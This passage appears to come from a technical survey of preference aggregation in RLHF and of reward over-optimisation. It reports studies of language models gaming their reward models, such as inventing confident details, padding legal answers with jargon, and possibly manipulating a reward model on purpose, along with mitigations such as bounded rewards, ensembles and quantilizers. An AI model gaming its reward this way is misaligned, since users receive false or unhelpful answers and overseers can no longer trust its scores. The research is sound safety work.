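A model can have high average utility and still give a minority of users poor results. Treating all users the same can also lower the average. Suppose half of users value the first of two responses at 1 and the second at 0, and the other half value them the other way around. Any model that treats everyone the same has an average utility of 0.5, but a model that is given each user's group can reach 1.

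Brodkey and colleagues extend the guarantee for Nash learning to groups that developers choose in advance. Their method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), keeps a separate mixture of responses for each group. A user who belongs to several groups gets a weighted combination of their mixtures. After each comparison, GLHF updates the mixtures of all the user's groups. With enough data, the limit of about β/2 holds for every group at once, measured against the best single mixture for that group. If members of a group share a favourite response and the KL constraint allows the model to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

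One test of GLHF used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. It treated the ratings as utilities, simulated one comparison per person for training, and used other people's ratings to measure the results. The six overlapping groups included one with everyone and others based on age, gender and coffee expertise. The second column below comes from a similar test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 played people with different backgrounds and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?"

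| Method | Worst group's distortion, coffee | Worst group's distortion, answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF treating everyone as one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance of each option | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For the worst-served group, choosing coffee at random was better than Nash learning, which helped the average drinker at the expense of some groups. The simulated comparisons contained no mistakes except for ties, so the theory offered no guarantees here. GLHF still did better than Nash learning when Brodkey and colleagues added noise. They chose the coffee groups after looking at a separate part of the data, partly to find groups with unusual tastes, so the gains may be smaller for other groups.

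Personalisation helps only if people can receive different responses, so it would not help Ana and Ben, who want to go on holiday together. The coffee results also assume that a one-point difference in rating means the same for everyone.

Some developers may also care about how evenly a model distributes its benefits. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of users and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but multiplying the utilities of one person from each half gives 4 for the first response and 3 for the second, so a rule based on products favours the more equal one. A single comparison per person does not provide enough information to apply such a rule, because an evenly split vote may mean that nobody cares or that the two halves disagree strongly. Under certain assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons per person are enough to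 tell these cases apart.

### Asking people for ratings

If comparisons don't show how strongly people prefer one response to another, developers could ask users to rate responses instead. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model trained to predict ratings by minimising squared error learns the average rating of each response, even without data on who gave which rating. A utilitarian developer wants this average, provided that users rate honestly and on a shared scale.

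But people who care about the result have a reason to exaggerate their preferences. Suppose the users in the earlier example, who gain 0.1 or lose 0.9 from Y, rate responses from 0 to 1.

| Ratings | Average for Y minus average for Z |
|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | −0.30 |
| The 60% who prefer Y exaggerate their gap to 1 | +0.24 |
| Everyone exaggerates their gap to 1 | +0.20 |

If everyone exaggerates, the ratings contain no more information than a vote, and Y wins because more people prefer it.

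People can manipulate comparisons too. In the paraphrase example, Z won with a Borda count of 70%. If the 60% who prefer Y falsely report that they prefer the paraphrase to Z, Z's count falls to 40% and the paraphrase's rises to 50%, so Y wins with 60%.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a training method as strategyproof if no labeller can expect to get a model they prefer by misrepresenting their preferences. A weaker version allows a small gain. According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, the paper's method is approximately strategyproof and uses a median of separate estimates, which limits the effect of extreme ones.

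Wojtowicz and colleagues study a different approach, in which people vote on each decision the system will face. The vote counts only which option each person prefers, so exaggerating the strength of a preference has no effect, but neither does reporting it honestly. Another strategyproof rule picks one person at random and follows their preferences. In the example with utilities of 0.1 and 0.9, this rule chooses Y 60% of the time and gives an average utility of 0.18, half of what Z would give.

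Paid annotators have little stake in the answers, so they are probably less likely to manipulate them than organised groups that want a chatbot to favour their views. But honest people can also use the same scale differently. Whitfill and Slocum acknowledge this risk in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* for the sums their labellers stated.

One way to adjust for such differences is to rescale each person's ratings so that their favourite response gets 1 and their least favourite gets 0. If Y and Z are the only responses, gaps of 0.1 and 0.9 both become 1, and Y wins by 0.20, as it does when everyone exaggerates.

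The result changes if we add a third response, W, that nobody wants. Suppose the 60% value Y, Z and W at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the 40% value them at 0, 0.9 and 0. Stretching leaves the first group's ratings unchanged and raises the second group's rating of Z to 1. Z's average rating is now 0.34 higher than Y's. Adding W has reversed the decision between Y and Z, even though nobody changed their mind about either. Arrow's conditions were meant to rule out this kind of reversal.

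## What happens when scores are optimised hard

A reward model with some errors can still help avoid obviously bad responses. But optimisation searches for the highest score, and a response can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Harder optimisation finds more of the overrated responses.

Suppose a reward model's score is true quality plus an error, and the two are independent and follow bell curves with mean zero and the same spread. On average, half of any score is then error, so responses that score 1 have an average true quality of 0.5, and those that score 6 have an average of 3. Real reward models are often worse at the extremes because annotators mostly compare ordinary responses, which makes the highest scores largely extrapolation.

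### A plan that depends on one extreme score

Suppose an AI agent uses a reward model to choose between two plans. The first is certain to lead to an outcome that scores 4. The second has a 1% chance of leading to an outcome that scores 1,000, and otherwise leads to one that scores 0. The second plan's average score is 10, so an agent that maximises the average score chooses it.

Suppose the agent first passes each score through the Bradley–Terry formula, also called the sigmoid function. The outcomes keep their order, but the agent now prefers the sure plan.

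| Scores of best, middle and worst outcomes | Sure plan | Gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 4 and 0 | 4 | 10 | Gamble |
| 24, 4 and 0 | 4 | 0.24 | Sure plan |
| Sigmoid of the first row: 1.00, 0.98 and 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.51 | Sure plan |

All three rows rank the outcomes identically, so a ranking can't show which row to use. It hardly helps to assume Bradley–Terry noise. With raw scores, the gamble is better only if the best outcome scores more than 400. But even if it scores only 24, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that all but one person in 500 million would prefer it to the outcome that scores 4. No developer could collect enough votes to distinguish 24 from 400.

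### How the true score rises and falls

Reward over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising a reward model's score without a matching improvement in true quality. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with the gold model and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

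The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-n sampling: d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β·ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. After peaking, the gold score falls back to its starting level at twice the peak distance with best-of-n sampling, and at about 2.7 times the peak distance with reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more labels produced better gold scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods.

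Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores for each prompt, so errors in the gaps between scores can't explain why the gold score fell. The proxies must have ranked some of the highest-scoring responses wrongly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that adds a constant to every true score still ranks responses perfectly, so best-of-n sampling with it cannot make responses worse.

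A single mistake in the ranking is enough to make true acceptability rise and then fall. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model gives two common responses 49% of the time each and a rare one 2% of the time. The common responses have true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and rewards of 0.62 and 0.48. The rare response has a true acceptability of only 0.4 but the highest reward, 0.64. The table shows the results of applying best-of-n sampling to this model.

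| Samples | Chance of returning the rare response | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.635 | 0.537 |
| 256 | 99% | 0.640 | 0.403 |

No increasing transformation of the rewards would change the last column. But with a KL penalty, the gaps between rewards determine how far the penalty's weight, γ, must fall before the mistake matters. The rare response scores only 0.02 higher than the best response, so the two become equally likely only when γ falls to about 0.006. If the rare response's score were 5, this would happen at a γ of about 1.4. A mistake in the order is therefore more dangerous if the reward model also exaggerates the gap.

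Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extrapolation. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and training then produces answers far longer than any in the data. The simple independent errors described earlier would slow the rise in true quality but never reverse it. In these experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early and did not raise it at a given distance from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

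They also warn that their formulas may fail for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that this kind of failure is especially hard to observe when optimisation is weak, so not seeing it in weak systems gives little reassurance that strong ones will avoid it.

### Results from newer models

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models. They trained each language model for 600 steps against a reward model built from one of the two families, and used the average of two larger reward models as the gold score. The third column below shows how much of the increase in the proxy score had no matching increase in the gold score. The last two columns come from separate tests of the language models on factual questions and on questions about studies, laws and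 places that don't exist.

| Language model | Reward model | Unmatched share of gain | Invented details about nonexistent things | Left factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before training | – | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | Before training | – | 95% | 21% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 100% | 10% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 30% | 98% |

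The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident details, and the Llama one gave higher scores to signs of diligence, such as explaining how to look up an answer. Neither checked facts, and the language models learned to produce whatever their reward model scored highly.

The gold score levelled off and ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. The unmatched shares depend on treating one standard deviation of the proxy score as equal to one of the gold score, so a different rescaling would change them. It wouldn't change the rates of invention and non-answers, which are based on counts.

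Other experiments found larger declines. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on medical rubrics and tested them on a different medical benchmark. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score rose to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), GRPO training on legal reasoning raised the proxy reward but lowered accuracy on 320 held-out examples by 43 percentage points. The responses became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

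Over-optimisation doesn't always appear. Agnihotri and Kapoor saw no sign of it during training when they used, as the reward, a judge's calibrated probability that a maths answer was correct. But their runs lasted only 100 steps, and the declines in the medical experiment began after more than 200. Step counts are hard to compare across different training settings, but a short run is weak evidence that over-optimisation won't appear in a long one.

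### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty is meant to limit over-optimisation by reducing the reward as the model moves away from the starting model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail. A tail is heavy if the chance of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows, so extreme errors are rare but more likely than under a normal distribution.

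Suppose a trained model assigns a total probability of 10/t to responses that score above t, and leaves relative probabilities unchanged within that group and among the remaining responses. Its average score then rises by at least 10. The table shows the KL divergence this requires for a light tail and a heavy one.

| t | If the chance of exceeding t was e^(−t) | If the chance of exceeding t was 1/t³ |
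|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.7 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 10.0 | 0.002 |

With the heavy tail, the model can get the same increase with almost no divergence by giving responses with more extreme scores, but less often. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, the average can be arbitrarily high while the divergence is arbitrarily small. If true quality has a light tail, such a small divergence leaves its average almost unchanged. The model can then score extremely high while being almost no better than when it started. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

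Both columns of the table can describe the same ranking of responses. If a score s has the light tail, e^(s/3) has the heavy one. Whether a tail is heavy depends on how the reward model spaces out its highest scores, and a ranking doesn't include that spacing.

The theorem proves that such models exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises average quality without limit if true quality has no upper limit, quality and error are independent, and both have light tails.

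This result depends on error being independent of true quality. In one of their examples, true quality follows a standard bell curve. Responses within one standard deviation of the average have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other responses have no error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but a score of 6 almost certainly comes from a response in the middle group with a large error. Average quality therefore stays less than one standard deviation above where it started, however high a score we select for. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) even gives a case in which lighter-tailed errors make true quality fall faster.

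Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores from two old open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for strings of text that Starling would score unusually high. A model that produced the best string 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, but its KL divergence from the chat model would be 13.35, because the chat model was so unlikely to produce that string.

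These results are evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those models. But a sample of 16,000 contains little information about rarer responses, and errors can depend on quality even when scores are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think such dependence explains why true quality fell in the experiments with gold reward models.

A penalty based on Rényi divergence, which can give more weight to large increases in the probability of rare responses, may also help. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that limiting this divergence prevents the average score from growing without limit for some heavy tails. The proof doesn't cover tails as heavy as 1/t³, and limiting the proxy score doesn't ensure that true quality improves.

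### Bounded rewards

A reward that can't exceed a fixed limit can't have a heavy tail. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose Preference as Reward (PAR), which uses

σ(score − reference score)

as the reward, averaged over several reference responses to the same prompt. This is the log-sigmoid transformation without the logarithm, so it is bounded below as well as above.

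Gemma2-2B, a small language model, was trained separately with each of several rewards for one pass through the data. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred each trained model to the starting model, adjusted for response length.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score standardised by its running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0% |
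| Log-sigmoid of the score minus a reference | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled to between 0 and 1 by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

PAR did best, but rescaling the rewards to between 0 and 1 did nearly as well. At any moment, this is a positive linear transformation, so it preserves the relative gaps between rewards. But it also shrinks the rewards, which makes the KL penalty relatively stronger. Fu and colleagues also improved the win rate by raising the KL penalty's weight from 0.01 to 0.1. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making the rewards smaller rather than from improving the relative gaps between them.

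Another reason they suggest is that large rewards destabilise the predictions of the critic, a second network that their main training method uses to predict future rewards. PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. PAR also made little difference to the best checkpoint in each run, and Qwen3-4B did not collapse even with raw scores. PAR mainly kept the model good for longer, which gave developers more time to stop training.

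Bounding a reward also sets the agent's attitude to risk. As the score rises, the sigmoid steepens up to the reference and flattens beyond it, so the agent seeks risk below the reference and is cautious above it. In the planning example, the sure plan got the higher reward when the reference score was 0. If the reference score is 10, the sure plan gets 0.0025 and the gamble gets 0.0100, so the agent gambles.

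Bounds can also hide real disasters. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose huge gains and losses are real rather than errors in the reward. Suppose one strategy earns 1% on 99 days out of 100 and loses everything on the remaining day, while a safer one earns 0.5% every day. The risky strategy's average daily return is −0.01%. If a developer clips returns to between −1% and 1%, its average becomes 0.98%, and the agent chooses it. A developer should therefore bound a reward only after deciding whether its extreme values are mistakes or matter for the decision.

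### Ensembles, early stopping and new labels

Averaging several reward models reduces errors that they don't share. If five models' errors have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the average has 60% of the error variance of one model, and adding more models cannot reduce it below 50%. The scores must also be on a common scale, or the model with the most spread-out scores will dominate the average. Fu and colleagues tested a related method called WARM, which averages the parameters of several reward models. With five models, WARM achieved a win rate of 60.7% in the experiment above, but a developer has to train all five.

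Averaging reward models' scores cannot correct a mistake that every model makes. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, neither the Qwen nor the Llama reward model penalised responses for accepting a wrong answer that the user had suggested, so an average of their scores would not have penalised them either.

Early stopping avoids the decline if developers know when true quality peaks, but the proxy score usually keeps rising past that point. With PAR, the reward levelled off while the win rate was still high, so developers could stop training at that plateau. Stopping early also gives up any real improvement further training would have brought.

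Developers can also collect new labels on the trained model's responses and retrain the reward model. If the constants α and β stay the same in every round, Gao and colleagues' formula implies that k rounds raise the final gold score by β·d·ln k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports diminishing gains from retraining. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a reward model trained only on numerical scores was over-optimised within 200 steps after every update. One that also learned from an expert model's written feedback was significantly more robust to over-optimisation.

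### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a method that limits how hard an agent optimises. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from her employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates the problem with an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Her alternative, a quantilizer, starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the ones people take. It ranks these actions by score and picks at random from a top fraction of them, so it uses only the order of the scores. Quantile rules for choosing between lotteries, by contrast, compare the outcomes within each lottery.

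A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% makes no action more than 100 times as likely as it was originally. An action that people take once in a million times therefore comes up at most once in 10,000, however high its score. The expected harm is also at most 100 times that of ordinary behaviour, which is a useful guarantee only if ordinary behaviour is very safe. Best-of-100 sampling also makes no response more than 100 times as likely, so the same limit on expected harm applies.

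In the example with the rare, overrated response, a quantilizer that samples from the top half of responses gives an average acceptability of 0.88. Sampling from the top 10% gives 0.80, and sampling from the top 2%, which contains only the bad response, gives 0.40. A quantilizer works when the errors are a small part of the fraction it samples from, but it still fails if the order is wrong throughout that fraction.

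*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a similar result for agents that observe false rewards in some states. An agent that picks at random among states with high observed rewards loses little on average if few states have false rewards. Softmax rules have no comparable guarantee. They favour higher scores exponentially, so they depend on the gaps between scores. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a softmax version of best-of-n sampling on robot-control models with 75 candidates. It found only a modest benefit, and no setting was best for both safe completion and avoiding violations under every type of error.

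A quantilizing agent gives up the very best actions along with the overrated ones. *When to use quantilization* argues that quantilizing is worthwhile when some fairly common actions are much better than typical behaviour, and that otherwise the agent should imitate people.

A quantilizer has to rank plans before it can sample from the top ones. When the plans are risky, it also needs more than a ranking of outcomes, as in the planning example, where it would have to rank the sure plan against the gamble.
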